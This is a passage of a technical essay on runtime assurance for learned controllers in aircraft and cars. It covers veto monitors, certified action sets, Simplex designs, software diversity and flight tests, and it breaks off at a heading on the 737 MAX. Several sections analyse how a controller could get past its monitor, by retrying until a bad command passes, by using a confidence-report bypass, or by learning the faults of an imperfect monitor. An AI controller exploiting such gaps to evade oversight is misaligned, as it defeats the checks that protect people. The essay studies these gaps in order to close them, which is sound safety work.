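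Finally, Auto GCAS protects the life of the F-16 pilot who can turn it off. That pilot has a strong reason to tolerate an occasional mistake, whereas the operator of a weapon would be tolerating vetoes that protect somebody else. Even so, the designers thought it necessary to put the pilot's convenience ahead of the pilot's rescue.

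## Check what the monitor can observe

Auto GCAS could not help the disoriented pilot near Osan because the aircraft had lost reliable attitude data. The standard safety proof for a veto layer does not account for this kind of failure. Hobbs and colleagues define the layer as working from the proposed command and the machine's true state, but a real monitor has only sensor readings and an estimate calculated from them.

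*Learning Robust Markov Models for Safe Runtime Monitoring* (2026) gives the example of a monitor that warns a landing aircraft about vehicles on the ground. The monitor receives vehicle positions from a perception system, and these may differ from the real positions. Even a monitor that makes the best possible use of this data can then misjudge the risk.

In *Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation*, Wan, Xie and colleagues (2026) work out how much of the guarantee still holds when the monitor's observations are incomplete. They show that a monitor that evaluates proposals one at a time can fail badly, and that no monitor can reliably distinguish situations that produce similar data.

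### A controller that keeps trying

A monitor that works from noisy data will sometimes pass a bad command. Suppose engineers tune it so that each bad command has a 5% chance of passing. If the primary controller proposes one command per step, the risk of carrying out a bad command is at most 5% per step. But many learned controllers generate several candidates, or try again after a veto, and the machine carries out the first one that passes, so the risk per step can exceed 5%.

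Suppose every candidate is bad and the test errors are independent. The monitor rejects each candidate with probability 0.95, so it rejects all k of them with probability 0.95^k. Writing α for the 5%, the chance that a bad command gets through is

1 − (1 − α)^k

This comes to 0.40 after 10 tries and 0.92 after 50. Retrying alone is enough to cause this, even if the controller isn't working against the monitor.

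The risk that a bad candidate passes depends on how the monitor's errors are related. If one faulty distance reading makes every candidate look safe, retrying adds no risk and the total stays at 5%. At the other extreme, if the errors never coincide, the risk for k bad candidates is k times 5%, so one of 20 is certain to pass. An engineer therefore can't work out the whole system's risk from the 5% figure alone.

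Even that figure may not hold outside the data used to set it. *RESCUE* (2026) evaluates monitors for learned robot policies. One monitor had a threshold set for a 5% false-alarm rate, but the actual rate was 26.5%. Another had a false-alarm rate of only 2.3%, yet intervening on its alarms still did more harm than good by the paper's estimate. False alarms are errors on the side of caution, but when their rate is about five times its target, there is little reason to trust that the threshold limits missed failures as intended.

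### Certify the whole set

Wan and colleagues' remedy is to compute a set of acceptable actions before looking at any proposed command. Engineers then control the probability that the set contains even one bad action. If that probability is 5%, the controller can try a thousand commands in one step and the risk of carrying out a bad one is still at most 5%, because any command carried out must come from that same set.

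The probability of a faulty set is the right quantity to control because it equals the worst-case risk over all controllers. The worst possible controller has access to the true state and the certified set, and picks a bad action whenever the set contains one, so it takes a bad action exactly when the set is faulty. No requirement weaker than a bound on this probability could give the same guarantee for all controllers.

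The monitor can build such a set in three steps:

1. Use the sensor data to find a region that contains the true state with high probability.
2. For every state in the region, find the actions after which the fallback could still keep the machine safe.
3. Certify only the actions that are acceptable in all of those states.

Suppose the vehicle is heading for the wall at 3 m/s and its distance sensor, which is accurate to half a metre, reads 8 metres. The true distance could be as little as 7.5 metres. Half a second of full throttle is acceptable only from 7.75 metres or more, so the monitor can't certify it. It can certify any acceleration up to about 0.87 m/s² for that half second, because the vehicle could then stop in time even from 7.5 metres. A more accurate sensor would let the monitor certify a wider range of accelerations. Poor sensors therefore make this kind of system more cautious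 but not more dangerous, provided that their stated accuracy is right.

If the last two steps are fixed calculations, they add no statistical risk. The chance of breaking a safety rule over a whole mission is then at most the chance that the region ever fails to contain the true state, plus any risk remaining in the proof of the fallback.

The region is easy to get wrong because it must hold for all variables and for the whole mission at once. If a state has 13 independent variables, each with a 95% confidence interval, the chance that all 13 intervals are right is 0.95¹³, or about 51%. The risk also adds up over time. If the region may miss the true state with probability 0.1% at each step, the bound on the total risk reaches 100% after 1,000 steps and guarantees nothing.

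Safety filters and shields already work with sets, because a barrier condition or a list of safe actions covers every possible proposal. Retrying can't defeat them if they receive the true state and their models are correct. Wan and colleagues treat safety filters, shields and the Simplex architecture as special cases in which the region is a single point.

### Leave no way round the monitor

The guarantee also needs what Wan and colleagues call the no-bypass condition. The machine may carry out a proposal only if it belongs to the certified set; otherwise the fallback takes over. The primary controller must have no other route to the actuators. If it can reach them directly even 1% of the time, the proof doesn't cover what it does then.

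A bypass can also be a rule in the monitor's own software. Wan and colleagues give the example of a shortcut that skips the check whenever the controller reports high confidence. A controller that always reported full confidence would never be checked. The monitor can safely let the controller narrow the certified set to the actions it prefers, because removing actions can't add a bad one. A reviewer should therefore check whether anything the controller sends to the monitor could make the set larger.

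When these conditions hold, the safety argument remains valid even if a team replaces the controller mid-mission. A bad controller only makes the fallback take over more often.

### When two situations produce similar data

Suppose a car is approaching a stretch of road that may be blocked. The monitor should veto driving on if the road is blocked and allow it otherwise, but the monitor must decide from the sensor data alone.

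The total variation distance, δ, measures how well the data separate the two cases. Any event in the data, such as "the sensor reports an object within 50 metres", has a probability when the road is clear and a probability when it is blocked. The largest difference between these two probabilities for any event is δ. It ranges from 0, when the data follow the same distribution in both cases and cannot be used to tell them apart, to 1, when the data separate the cases perfectly.

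Wan and colleagues prove that for any monitor

missed detection + false veto + δ ≥ 1

Here, missed detection is the probability that the monitor lets the car drive on when the road is blocked, and false veto is the probability that it stops the car when the road is clear.

The proof uses the probability that the monitor allows the car to drive on. The monitor's decision depends only on the data, and perhaps on a random number it draws, so this probability can differ by at most δ between the two cases. It equals the missed-detection rate on a blocked road and 1 minus the false-veto rate on a clear road. So 1 minus the false-veto rate is at most the missed-detection rate plus δ, which rearranges to the inequality.

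If δ is 0.9 and the designers accept 1% missed detection, the false-veto rate must be at least 1 − 0.9 − 0.01 = 0.09, or 9%. For example, suppose a camera works perfectly nine times in ten and otherwise returns a blank image, whatever is on the road. To keep missed detection at 1%, the monitor can let the car drive on after only one blank image in ten. It has to stop the car after the other nine, so it stops the car in 9% of the cases where the road is clear.

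The 9% is a minimum, and many sensors do worse. If the data are a single reading with normally distributed noise, δ = 0.9 means the average readings on a clear and a blocked road are about 3.3 standard deviations apart. The best monitor that misses 1% of blocked roads would then stop the car on about 17% of clear roads.

The proof applies however the monitor works, so a larger neural network or a faster computer won't help. More data may help. If the camera's blank images occur at random, a second picture leaves only one case in a hundred undecided and raises δ to 0.99, but if fog causes them, the second picture will be blank too. *Information-Driven Active Perception for k-step Predictive Safety Monitoring* (2026) proposes monitors that choose which sensors to query, because a monitor that passively receives occasional data soon becomes overly cautious. Choosing sensors works only if one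 of them can distinguish the two cases, so it would not help a weapon whose sensors return the same data for a civilian and a combatant.

### What designers can do instead

The inequality rules out settling such an ambiguity while the machine is running, but the machine may still be able to operate safely. Wan and colleagues describe the options:

- **Rule out the dangerous situation by design.** If a fence keeps people off a railway line, the train's monitor doesn't have to tell people from signposts.
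- **Allow only actions that are safe in both situations.** The warehouse robot that couldn't distinguish between two positions of the cart could stay where it was, because that was safe in either case.
- **Use the fallback.** If no proposal is safe in both situations, the monitor certifies nothing and the fallback takes over.

The last option needs a fallback that is safe in both situations. A car can usually brake without information about what is ahead, but Auto GCAS needs data on which way up the aircraft is to fly its recovery. Designers can also accept a stated amount of risk, as with the probabilistic shields. They are then choosing which errors to make, and the inequality still applies.

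### A second obstacle detector

*Perception Simplex* (Bansal, Kim and colleagues, 2022) applies the first option to self-driving cars. It reviews public investigations of four fatal crashes involving automated driving. In three, the system did not detect a vehicle or crash barrier in its path. In the fourth, it kept changing its classification of a pedestrian and eventually ignored them.

The car's primary controller is Baidu's Apollo 5.0, a complete driving system that uses neural networks to detect objects. The design adds a much simpler detector that uses only lidar, which measures distances with laser beams. This detector checks each vertical column of laser points from the road upward and reports an obstacle if the slope changes by more than 10 degrees from one point to the next.

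This detector doesn't identify the obstacle. Bansal and colleagues show that avoiding a collision doesn't require identification, because the car has to stay out of the same space whether a lorry or a wall is there. The monitor then compares the two detectors' results. If the lidar detector finds an obstacle that the neural networks missed, and the car could hit it within the time it needs to stop, the fallback applies the brakes.

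The advantage of such a simple method is that engineers can calculate what it will always detect. *Verifiable Obstacle Detection* (2022), an earlier paper on the same detector, chose a classical algorithm because nobody could analyse a neural network in this way. The resulting rule has the form

y ≥ kx + b

An obstacle x metres away is certain to be found if its height y is at least kx + b, where k and b depend on the lidar and the settings. For an obstacle of a given height, this gives a distance D within which the detector can't miss it. A car with speed v, processing delay L and braking a can therefore always stop in time if

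vL + v²/(2a) ≤ D

In the simulated car, which brakes at 7.5 m/s² after a delay of 0.01 seconds, the speed limit is 17.71 m/s, or about 64 km/h. These figures imply that D is only about 21 metres for an obstacle as tall as the back of a saloon car, although the lidar has a range of 100 metres. Below the speed limit, the car detects any stationary obstacle of that height while it still has room to stop.

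The assumed delay of 10 milliseconds looks too short, because the worst processing times that Bansal and colleagues measured for the detector and the monitor add up to about 48 milliseconds. The longer delay only lowers the limit to 17.4 m/s, so it makes little difference here.

Weather has a much larger effect. The paper's rule of thumb is that haze cuts the lidar's range to a tenth and dense fog cuts it to a hundredth. The speed limit would be about 12 m/s at a range of 10 metres. At 1 metre, the method would not work at any speed, because it needs a laser point on the road in front of the obstacle and the lowest beam reaches the ground 3.9 metres away. The car therefore also needs a reliable way to measure visibility, which Bansal and colleagues leave to other researchers. Highly reflective, absorbent or transparent surfaces can also make the lidar fail.

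The team tested the detector on 16 clear-weather scenes that the driverless-car company Waymo recorded on real roads. Of the labelled obstacles, 7,565 posed a risk of collision, and an automatic comparison flagged 163 of these as possible misses. The researchers inspected the 163 by hand and concluded that the detector had missed none. In 153 cases the label was larger than the object or in the wrong place, and in the other 10 the detector had split one vehicle into two. This strongly supports the rule in good weather, though the researchers were judging their own detector and many of the 7,565 were the same objects in successive frames.

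They also ran about 2,400 simulations with a vehicle standing in the car's path, and deleted the obstacle from the neural networks' output in a third of them. At speeds below the limit, the worst outcomes were the same as if the car had braked from the first instant. Above it, the car collided more often than it would have with immediate braking.

The guarantee covers stationary obstacles and those moving away, but not a car that pulls out of a side road. It also covers only failures to detect an obstacle, not bad decisions about how to respond to one. If a deer jumps into the road and the neural networks miss it, the fallback brakes. Once they detect the deer, the fallback releases the brakes, even if the car then hits the deer, because the monitor can't determine whether swerving or braking would cause a worse accident.

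### Let the monitor use the learned system's output

A monitor without lane information may brake for a vehicle parked safely in the next lane. *Synergistic Simplex* tries to reduce such false vetoes by passing information both ways between the learned system and the safety layer.

When the monitor rejects a proposal, it reports the broken constraint to the learned system and requests a new proposal. If the second proposal passes, the car carries it out; otherwise the fallback takes over. Because this is a retry, the result of Wan and colleagues applies. The safety proof assumes that the monitor never passes a bad action, and under that assumption a second attempt does no harm. But if the monitor were a statistical test with an independent 5% chance of passing each bad proposal, the chance of passing at least one of two bad proposals would be almost 10%.

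The monitor uses the learned system's estimate of where the lanes are. If the lidar finds an obstacle that the learned system missed, the car brakes if the obstacle is in its own lane, only releases the throttle if it is in the next lane, and ignores it if it is further away. Safety standards normally forbid a safety layer from relying on unverified output like this. The paper argues that it is acceptable if the output and the function that the monitor guards are independent, meaning that neither feeds into the other. Lane detection meets this test because it and obstacle detection don't feed into each other. An earlier processing stage that feeds the obstacle detector does not, because a single fault there could mislead both the learned system and its monitor.

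The argument is weakest when obstacle detection and lane detection fail together. If the neural networks miss an obstacle straight ahead and also misplace the lane, Perception Simplex would still brake, while the new design might place the obstacle in the next lane and only release the throttle. The paper calculates that the risk in this case is higher than under Perception Simplex, though no higher than with no safety layer. It assumes that lane detection is correct and says that a car with faulty lane detection is unsafe anyway. But in the tested car, one neural network produces both outputs from the same sensors, so joint failures may not be rare.

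The tests assumed working sensors and stationary obstacles, and the team ran each design ten times in each situation:

| Design | Obstacle in the car's lane: collisions | Obstacle in the next lane: routes completed |
|---|---|---|
| Learned system alone | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Perception Simplex | 0 of 10 | 1 of 10 |
| With lane information | 0 of 10 | 7 of 10 |

No design hit the obstacle in the next lane. Ten runs without a collision are consistent with a true collision rate of up to about one in four, so the case for safety depends on the proof rather than the tests. The gain in completed routes is large enough that it is probably not due to chance.

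The first learned system couldn't accept constraints, so the team tested the request for a second proposal separately, with a different planner. In that test, the car completed 29 of 39 routes (74%) that had an undetected obstacle in its lane, by changing lanes before it had to brake. Nobody has yet tested both links together in one car.

### When some measurements may be false

All these designs assume that sensor data may be noisy but that no one has tampered with them. In *Runtime Assurance Under Measurement Attack*, Al-Eryani (2026) asks under what conditions a monitor can still decide whether to switch to the fallback when an attacker can corrupt some of its measurements. An error rate doesn't help here, because the attacker can choose the worst values at the worst time.

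Three thermometers in a tank can tolerate one false reading because the other two will agree, but if there are only two and they disagree, nothing shows which is wrong. In general, to tolerate q false measurements, the monitor must still be able to work out what it needs after any 2q measurements are removed. If it can't, a safe course of events and a dangerous one can produce identical data. In Wan and colleagues' terms, δ is then 0, and the missed-detection and false-veto rates add up to at least 1.

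The monitor needs only enough of the state to determine which side of the safety boundary the machine is on. Al-Eryani's example is a simulated mobile phone network with six cells, in which a learned controller shifts load between cells and must not overload them. Six measurements come from handsets, which an attacker might control, and two from counters inside the base stations, which an attacker can't falsify. The monitor can tolerate one false measurement if the safety rule covers the load in every cell, two if the rule covers only one cell, and three if it covers only the total load.

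Trusted measurements make a bigger difference. With three counters instead of two, the monitor can tolerate corruption in all six handset measurements rather than just one, because three counters are enough to determine the state of the whole network. The goal for designers is therefore to protect enough measurements to determine whether the system is safe from those alone.

Below that threshold, the monitor can still keep the network safe by acting on the worst state that fits the data. In one simulated attack, this held the deviation in load to 58% of the limit. A monitor that acted on a single misleading estimate never intervened, and the deviation reached 53 times the limit. The cautious approach causes false vetoes, and an attacker who controls enough measurements can trigger the fallback at will. These interruptions are tolerable only where the fallback is safe for long periods and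 the task can be delayed.

A monitor that reads only the messages of the agents it supervises can't tolerate any corruption. Al-Eryani tested a score that rates each agent by how well its reports agree with those of its peers. The score of an agent that was simply wrong fell from 1.00 to 0.02. But when all the agents drew correct conclusions from false measurements, no score fell below 0.48, even as the network left its safe range.

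Claims about how many false measurements a system can tolerate also need checking. When Al-Eryani fitted a model of the network to recorded data, an error of about 0.14% in the model raised the calculated number from one to three, although the network had not changed. The error made some states look distinguishable when they were not. The calculation gave the right answer again once it ignored differences too small to measure, so a supplier who quotes such a number should also state the smallest difference the calculation counts. These figures come from a simplified model of one small network and will differ for other systems.

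## Show that the veto layer itself is correct

Even with perfect sensors, a veto layer can fail because its software is wrong. Engineers must therefore show that the monitor, the switch and the fallback deserve more trust than the controller they supervise. To do this, engineers can test these parts, build several versions of them, or keep them simple enough to verify.

### How far testing can go

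*Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems* (Littlewood and Rushby, 2012) explains where aviation's target of one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours comes from. Suppose a fleet of 100 aircraft each fly 3,000 hours a year for 33 years, or about 10 million hours altogether. If ten systems can each fail catastrophically in ten ways, there are 100 ways to lose an aircraft. To keep the expected losses to no more than about one over the life of the fleet, each of the 100 failures must happen no more than once in a billion hours on average.

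In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli calculate how long it would take to test a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission. With one copy running, the first failure would take 1.14 million years on average. With 10,000 copies it would take 114 years, and one failure is too few for a good estimate.

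Fixing each bug as it appears and extrapolating the trend doesn't help much. Butler and Finelli tried this with data from a program whose testers had removed six bugs. If the trend continued, the program would meet the target once the testers had removed 23 bugs, but finding the 23rd alone would take about 340,000 years.

Software that rarely has to decide anything is an exception. The flight controller handles ten inputs a second. If a system handled only one a day, and each test took a tenth of a second, the same target would need about 1.3 years of testing. But testers must also check whether each answer was right, which can take much longer than running the test. Each kind of input must also make up the same share of the tests as it does of the inputs in real use.

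### Two programs can fail on the same input

If testing shows that two different programs each fail once in 1,000 inputs, the chance that both fail on the same input is one in a million only if their failures are independent.

Knight and Leveson's *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* tested whether separately written programs fail independently. Working on their own from the same specification, 27 students at two universities each wrote a program to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. Each program passed 200 acceptance tests and then ran on a million random test cases.

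Six of the programs never failed, and even the worst was right more than 99% of the time. But at least two programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, about ten times the roughly 126 expected if their failures were independent. On two inputs, eight programs failed at once.

One pair of programs shows how strongly failures could be correlated. Program 8, from the University of Virginia, failed on 323 inputs. Program 20, from the University of California at Irvine, failed on 936, including all 323 on which program 8 failed. If their failures had been independent, the two programs would probably never have failed on the same input.

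The students had made the same mistakes. For example, the programs had to check whether three points lay on a straight line. Seen from one of the points, the other two can be in the same direction or in opposite directions, and more than one student forgot one of these cases.

Even without shared mistakes, programs can fail together more often than they would if their failures were independent, because some inputs are harder than others. Suppose 1% of inputs are hard, and every program gets 10% of the hard ones wrong and none of the easy ones. Each program then fails on one input in 1,000. If two programs fail independently on the hard inputs, they both fail on 1% of those, which is one input in 10,000 overall, rather than the one in a million expected if their failures were independent across all inputs.

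Knight and Leveson used one small problem, and they say their result may not extend to others. They also don't conclude that multiple versions are useless. Littlewood and Rushby point to Airbus flight controls, which have run different programs side by side for a vast number of flying hours, apparently without a critical failure where the programs were diverse. Diversity probably helps, but nobody can say how much it helps a particular system.

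More testing can't show whether software versions fail independently. In an example from Butler and Finelli, each version fails once in 10,000 hours and joint failures occur once in 100,000 hours. A year of testing would probably show no joint failures. An engineer who then assumed independence would calculate that a system of three versions with a majority vote fails three times in 100 million hours. The true rate is more than 300 times that.

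Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026) notes that language models have made extra versions much cheaper to produce, and that people are experimenting with many versions of one specification. But programs written by one model come from the same training, so they aren't necessarily independent and may well share more mistakes than the students' programs did.

### Put the effort into something simple

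Sha argues that a team should spend its budget on one simple, reliable component instead of several complex ones. The University of Illinois slides put this into a formula for the chance that a program runs for time t without failing:

R = e^(−kCt/E)

Here C is the program's complexity, E is the effort put into it, and k is a constant. Failures increase with complexity and decrease with effort. A team that writes three versions on a fixed budget can put only a third of the effort into each.

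Take a program that would run for ten years between failures, on average, if it received the whole budget. The formula gives these chances of getting through one year:

| Design | Share of the budget | Chance of no system failure |
|---|---|---|
| One complex program | All of it | 90.5% |
| Three complex programs with a majority vote | A third each | 83.3% |
| One complex program and a backup with a tenth of its complexity | Half each | 99.6% |

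The three programs do worse than one, even though the calculation favors them by treating their failures as independent. The simple backup does best because a little effort makes a simple program much more reliable. It only has to keep the system safe, like the mechanical linkage that lets a driver steer when the power steering fails.

The formula is an illustration, since Sha chose it to fit general observations about software and didn't derive it from failure data. The 99.6% figure also assumes independent failures and a perfect switch. Language models reduce the effort of writing code, which weakens the part of the argument about budgets, although somebody still has to check each version. The case for simplicity needs a better basis, which Littlewood and Rushby provide.

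### A channel that might be perfect

Their idea came from the Sizewell B nuclear power station in Britain, where two protection systems can each shut down the reactor. The primary system has about 100,000 lines of code. Nobody could plausibly claim that it was free of faults, so its target was to fail on no more than one in 1,000 demands (occasions when the reactor has to shut down). The secondary system is hard-wired and much simpler.

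Call the complex channel A and the simple one B. B may be so simple that it has no design faults at all, in which case it will never fail, however long it runs. Littlewood and Rushby therefore don't ask how often B fails. They ask how likely it is that B is imperfect, meaning that it has at least one fault that could cause a critical failure. The system can fail only if A fails on this demand and B is imperfect, so

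P(system fails on a demand) ≤ P(A fails) × P(B is imperfect)

This multiplication is valid, although multiplying two failure rates is not. If A fails, the demand is probably a hard one, which makes B more likely to fail too. But whether B is imperfect is a fixed fact about its design that doesn't depend on the demand, so A's failure doesn't change the probability that B is imperfect.

If A fails once in 1,000 demands and there is a 1% chance that B is imperfect, the bound is 0.001 × 0.01 = 0.00001, or one failure in 100,000 demands. This bound is an average over two possibilities. There is a 99% chance that B is perfect and the system will never fail in this way, and a 1% chance that B is imperfect, in which case the system may be no better than A alone.

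The bound depends on four assumptions:

- **An imperfect B fails whenever A does.** This is deliberately pessimistic, so it can only make the estimate too high.
- **Only design faults count.** Engineers have to add hardware failures separately.
- **The channels share almost nothing.** A common sensor or a common misunderstanding of the requirements could defeat both.
- **A fails equally often whether or not B has a fault.**

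Assessors can never be sure of the third assumption, so Littlewood and Rushby add an allowance for shared faults. British nuclear guidance recommends claiming no better than one in 100,000 for these. Adding that to the product gives about one failure in 50,000 demands. As A and B improve, the allowance dominates the total. If A failed once in 10,000 demands and B had a one-in-10,000 chance of being imperfect, the product would be one in 100 million, but the total would still be about one in 100,000.

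The fourth assumption is reasonable for a reactor but not for every learned controller. A policy trained with its monitor switched on could learn to propose the bad actions that a faulty monitor accepts, and a controller that retries after each veto can find those actions without any training. A fault in B would then make A fail more often. The multiplication is still valid if the figure for A is an upper limit that holds even when the monitor is faulty, but testing A with a working monitor doesn't establish that limit.

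The two numbers need different kinds of evidence. Random testing can support a failure rate for A down to about one in 10,000 demands. The evidence for B is mainly a proof or an exhaustive analysis. Littlewood and Rushby consider a probability of imperfection between one in 100 and one in 10,000 credible for B, but they admit that nobody had experience estimating such probabilities. If the final tests reveal even one failure in B, the team can no longer claim that B is perfect and has to replace the whole channel.

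### Count the false vetoes too

Shutting down a reactor is safe, but an aircraft has to keep flying. Littlewood and Rushby therefore extend the bound to designs in which A does all the work and B is a monitor that can raise an alarm. The rate of missed detections is then at most

M₁ + (failure rate of A) × P(B is imperfect)

where M₁ covers faults in anything the two share, such as sensors. If A fails once in 100,000 hours and the monitor has a one-in-1,000 chance of being imperfect, the second term is one in 100 million hours.

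False vetoes are harder to limit than missed detections, because a faulty monitor can cause one on its own at any moment, whereas a missed detection requires A to fail first. Unless a false veto is harmless, Littlewood and Rushby suggest that the probability of the monitor having a fault that causes one should be about one in a million. A one-in-1,000 chance of imperfection is enough if tests show that even an imperfect monitor would intervene wrongly at a rate of only about one in 1,000.

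How strictly a veto layer must be checked depends on the harm a false veto could do. A needless fuel warning sends the pilots to a checklist, but a needless pull-up beneath another aircraft could kill them, so the pull-up monitor needs much stronger evidence that it is correct.

### A perfect monitor of the wrong thing

These calculations don't count most of the false activations in the replayed Cessna flights. In those cases, the software took control because it correctly followed a specification that classified ordinary landings as emergencies.

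Littlewood and Rushby describe how this happened on an Airbus A340 flying from Hong Kong to London in February 2005. Two engines stopped because their tanks were empty, although other tanks held plenty of fuel. Two computers managed the fuel, and the one that rated itself healthier was supposed to command the pumps. That computer couldn't send commands, but the health rating didn't take this fault into account. A separate device detected the low fuel level, but the warning computer ignored that device unless both fuel computers had failed.

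Littlewood and Rushby think the designers probably added that condition to avoid false alarms. The condition made the independent warning depend on the computers it was meant to check. Proving that each component met its requirements would not have helped, because the requirements were wrong. Littlewood and Rushby recommend monitoring a property taken directly from the safety argument for the whole aircraft, such as whether the fuel is in the right tanks. Such a monitor would have raised the alarm earlier in the flight.

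Even a well-chosen condition is only a sign of the danger. On American Airlines Flight 903 in 1997, a monitor blanked the pilots' displays because its designers considered a roll rate above 40 degrees per second impossible, but the stalled aircraft was rolling that fast. Littlewood and Rushby argue that "perfection" is the wrong measure because a condition may match the danger well in some situations and badly in others. Assessors need to estimate how often the condition is misleading and include that in the risk estimate.

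Hazard analysis can reduce the risk of a wrong specification. *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis* (2022) applies one such method to a neural network that flies an aircraft in formation under a veto layer. The analysts ask, for each command, what would happen if it were missing, unnecessary, badly timed or held for too long. They write a safety requirement for every dangerous case. This is more systematic than starting from the rules that are easiest to program, but it can only find dangers that the analysts think to look for.

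### Verify the parts and what they assume

Sha lists three properties to verify in a Simplex architecture. Faults in the complex software must not corrupt the trusted parts, the trusted parts must run on time, and the simple controller must work despite every fault that the designers have allowed for. In practice, that means proving something about each part, and each proof takes something for granted about the others:

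| Part | What engineers have to show | What the proof takes for granted |
|---|---|---|
| Monitor | It accepts a command only if the fallback could still cope afterwards | The state estimate is as accurate as stated, and the fallback performs as modelled |
| Switch | It sends the fallback's command after a veto, or if the monitor gives no answer | The primary controller has no other route to the actuators |
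| Fallback | It keeps the machine safe from every state in which it may take over | It receives control in time, and the machine still responds as modelled |
| Timing | Every trusted part meets its deadline, even if the primary controller crashes or hogs the processor | The worst-case running times are right |
| Isolation | The primary controller can't alter the memory or code of the trusted parts | The hardware and operating system enforce the separation |

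A reviewer can easily miss a mistake in how two correct proofs fit together. Suppose one team proves that the fallback can always stop the vehicle before the wall if it receives control within 0.1 seconds, and another proves that the switch always changes over within 0.2 seconds. At 4 m/s, the vehicle travels another 40 centimetres in the extra tenth of a second, which is enough to hit the wall. The reviewer should therefore compare the assumptions in each proof with what the other proofs establish.

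### Unsafe advice in ACAS X

Formal verification can find dangerous errors in a system that experts have designed carefully. ACAS X, a collision avoidance system that the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) developed for airliners, tells pilots to climb, descend or hold their course when another aircraft comes too close. It looks up its advice in a large table, which a computer worked out in advance by weighing the risk of a collision against the drawbacks of unnecessary alerts.

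Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues checked that advice in *A Formally Verified Hybrid System for the Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance System* (2015). For each type of advice, they worked out a safe region, which is the set of positions and speeds from which following the advice would keep the aircraft apart, under stated assumptions about how both aircraft fly. They proved these regions correct with a theorem prover, a program that checks every step of a proof. Then they compared the regions with the advice that a development version of ACAS X gave.

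In some situations the system gave advice that the theorem did not allow. An optimised table can do well on average and still be wrong in particular cases, and random simulation may never reach those cases. Comparing the system's advice with the theorem gave the developers specific encounters to examine before the system entered service.

The method also suits veto layers because engineers don't have to prove the whole system correct. They can prove a simple description of what is safe, then check a complicated table or program against it. But the proof holds only under its assumptions about how the aircraft move, so it doesn't cover a pilot who responds late or the wrong way.

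### What certifiers accept

Civil aviation guidance already gives credit for monitors. According to Littlewood and Rushby, an aircraft system can reach Level A with a main channel at Level C if its monitor meets Level A. Sha's autopilot example follows the same principle.

The main industry standard for runtime assurance is ASTM F3269, first published in 2017 for unmanned aircraft. It follows the Simplex pattern and allows several fallbacks. Ancel (2022) applies the approach to small drones with off-the-shelf autopilots and gives two conditions for the monitor. It must be independent of the system it watches, and it must be both simpler and at a higher assurance level. A second neural network trained on the same data would probably meet neither condition.

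US military aircraft have to satisfy the airworthiness criteria in the handbook MIL-HDBK-516C. For a neural controller, the natural argument is that the veto layer satisfies the safety criteria that the network can't. This argument works only for criteria that match what the layer enforces. A layer that enforces altitude and distance limits, for example, provides no evidence that the aircraft meets a criterion about structural loads.

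Grosvenor, Zemlyansky and colleagues (2026) report in *GURU* that guidance from the FAA and the European Union Aviation Safety Agency and a joint industry standard for AI in aircraft all put learned components behind an independently designed monitor with hard limits and human supervision. They also note that when the FAA introduced an AI-assisted airspace management system in September 2026, air traffic controllers remained responsible for keeping aircraft apart.

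Grosvenor and colleagues overstate the case when they claim in their abstract that nuclear, aviation and national security guidance "now requires this pattern". The guidance they list includes roadmaps, concept papers, a proposed rule and a standard still in development, and they acknowledge that these don't form a single certification regime. They also work for a company that is developing a product based on the pattern. Regulators seem to agree on the general design, but that agreement is not yet a settled route to certifying a learned flight controller.

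### Aircraft flown by AI

Military test programmes have moved ahead of certification. The best-documented case is the X-62A, a modified F-16 that AI agents flew in mock dogfights. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning* reports that the safety pilots could disengage the AI independently and never had to during the dogfights. This is good evidence of how the AI behaved in those flights, but weaker evidence of how well the safeguard works in an emergency, because the pilots never needed it.

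Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026) tested a veto layer more directly in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*. In September 2024, they installed a system called Guardrails on the X-62A and had a human pilot try to break its limits. Guardrails had to keep the aircraft between 18,700 and 22,700 feet, on one side of an invisible boundary, and between 0.2 and 4 g.

Guardrails simulates a fallback manoeuvre, a level 180-degree turn, and calculates h, the smallest safety margin during the turn. It then blends the pilot's command with the fallback's, which gets a weight of e^(−βh), where β sets how early the layer intervenes. Blending two commands can be dangerous, but the proof works here because the fallback's weight reaches 100% at the edge of the safe set, where h is 0.

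The aircraft stayed within the altitude limits and on the right side of the boundary, even while the pilot was steering hard towards it. It exceeded the g limits, though, by fractions of a g. The designers had limited the g that Guardrails could command, assuming that the aircraft would approach the commanded value smoothly without overshooting, but the real aircraft's response was more complicated. The team says that an extra margin or a better model could eliminate the overshoots, but they still violated a limit that was "guaranteed" under the model.

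The aircraft also bobbed near the altitude limits as control alternated between the pilot and the fallback. A stronger fallback would have reduced this, but the team wanted the pilot to keep some control. Guardrails also intervened higher above the altitude floor than it needed to.

Singletary and colleagues report success at all 14 test points, over five flights. Even if the tests were independent and typical of real use, the failure rate could still be as high as about one in five (at 95% confidence), so the case for safety must rest on the proof and its model. The flights also didn't test the layer with an AI pilot, which might push against the limits in ways that a human wouldn't. Singletary runs a company that develops this kind of technology.

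The US Air Force's collaborative combat aircraft, uncrewed jets meant to fly alongside crewed fighters, have no safety pilot on board. Aviation Week's *Collaborative Combat Aircraft Prototypes Progress On Autonomy Tests* (2026) reports that both prototypes, General Atomics' YFQ-42A and Anduril's YFQ-44A, are flying with mission autonomy, the software that carries out the tactical task. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Working with Collins, Shield AI to Build Autonomy Software* reports that on the YFQ-42A this software is separate from the software that flies the aircraft. In one test, Collins' mission software directed the aircraft for more than four hours while a person on the ground gave it commands.

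Trimble writes in *Nascent U.S. CCA Designs Head For Growing Export Market* that the YFQ-42 has a "system validator", which lets operators install autonomy software from different suppliers without compromising the safety of the flight controls. Simplex was already meant to make upgrades easy, and the validator extends this to software that its designers have never seen.

FlightGlobal reports that Japan and the United States plan joint research on runtime assurance for these aircraft, intended to inform how future uncrewed aircraft use AI. The plan suggests that neither government considers the problem solved.

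## Recognise how override layers fail

Accident reports are a good place to find failures that proofs and tests leave out. In the four cases below, official investigators examined a system whose job was to overrule a controller, block a shot or warn a crew in time. All four cases ended in deaths, so they can't show how often such systems work. But in each case, existing evidence could have revealed the weakness before anyone died.

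### Boeing 737 MAX: one false reading

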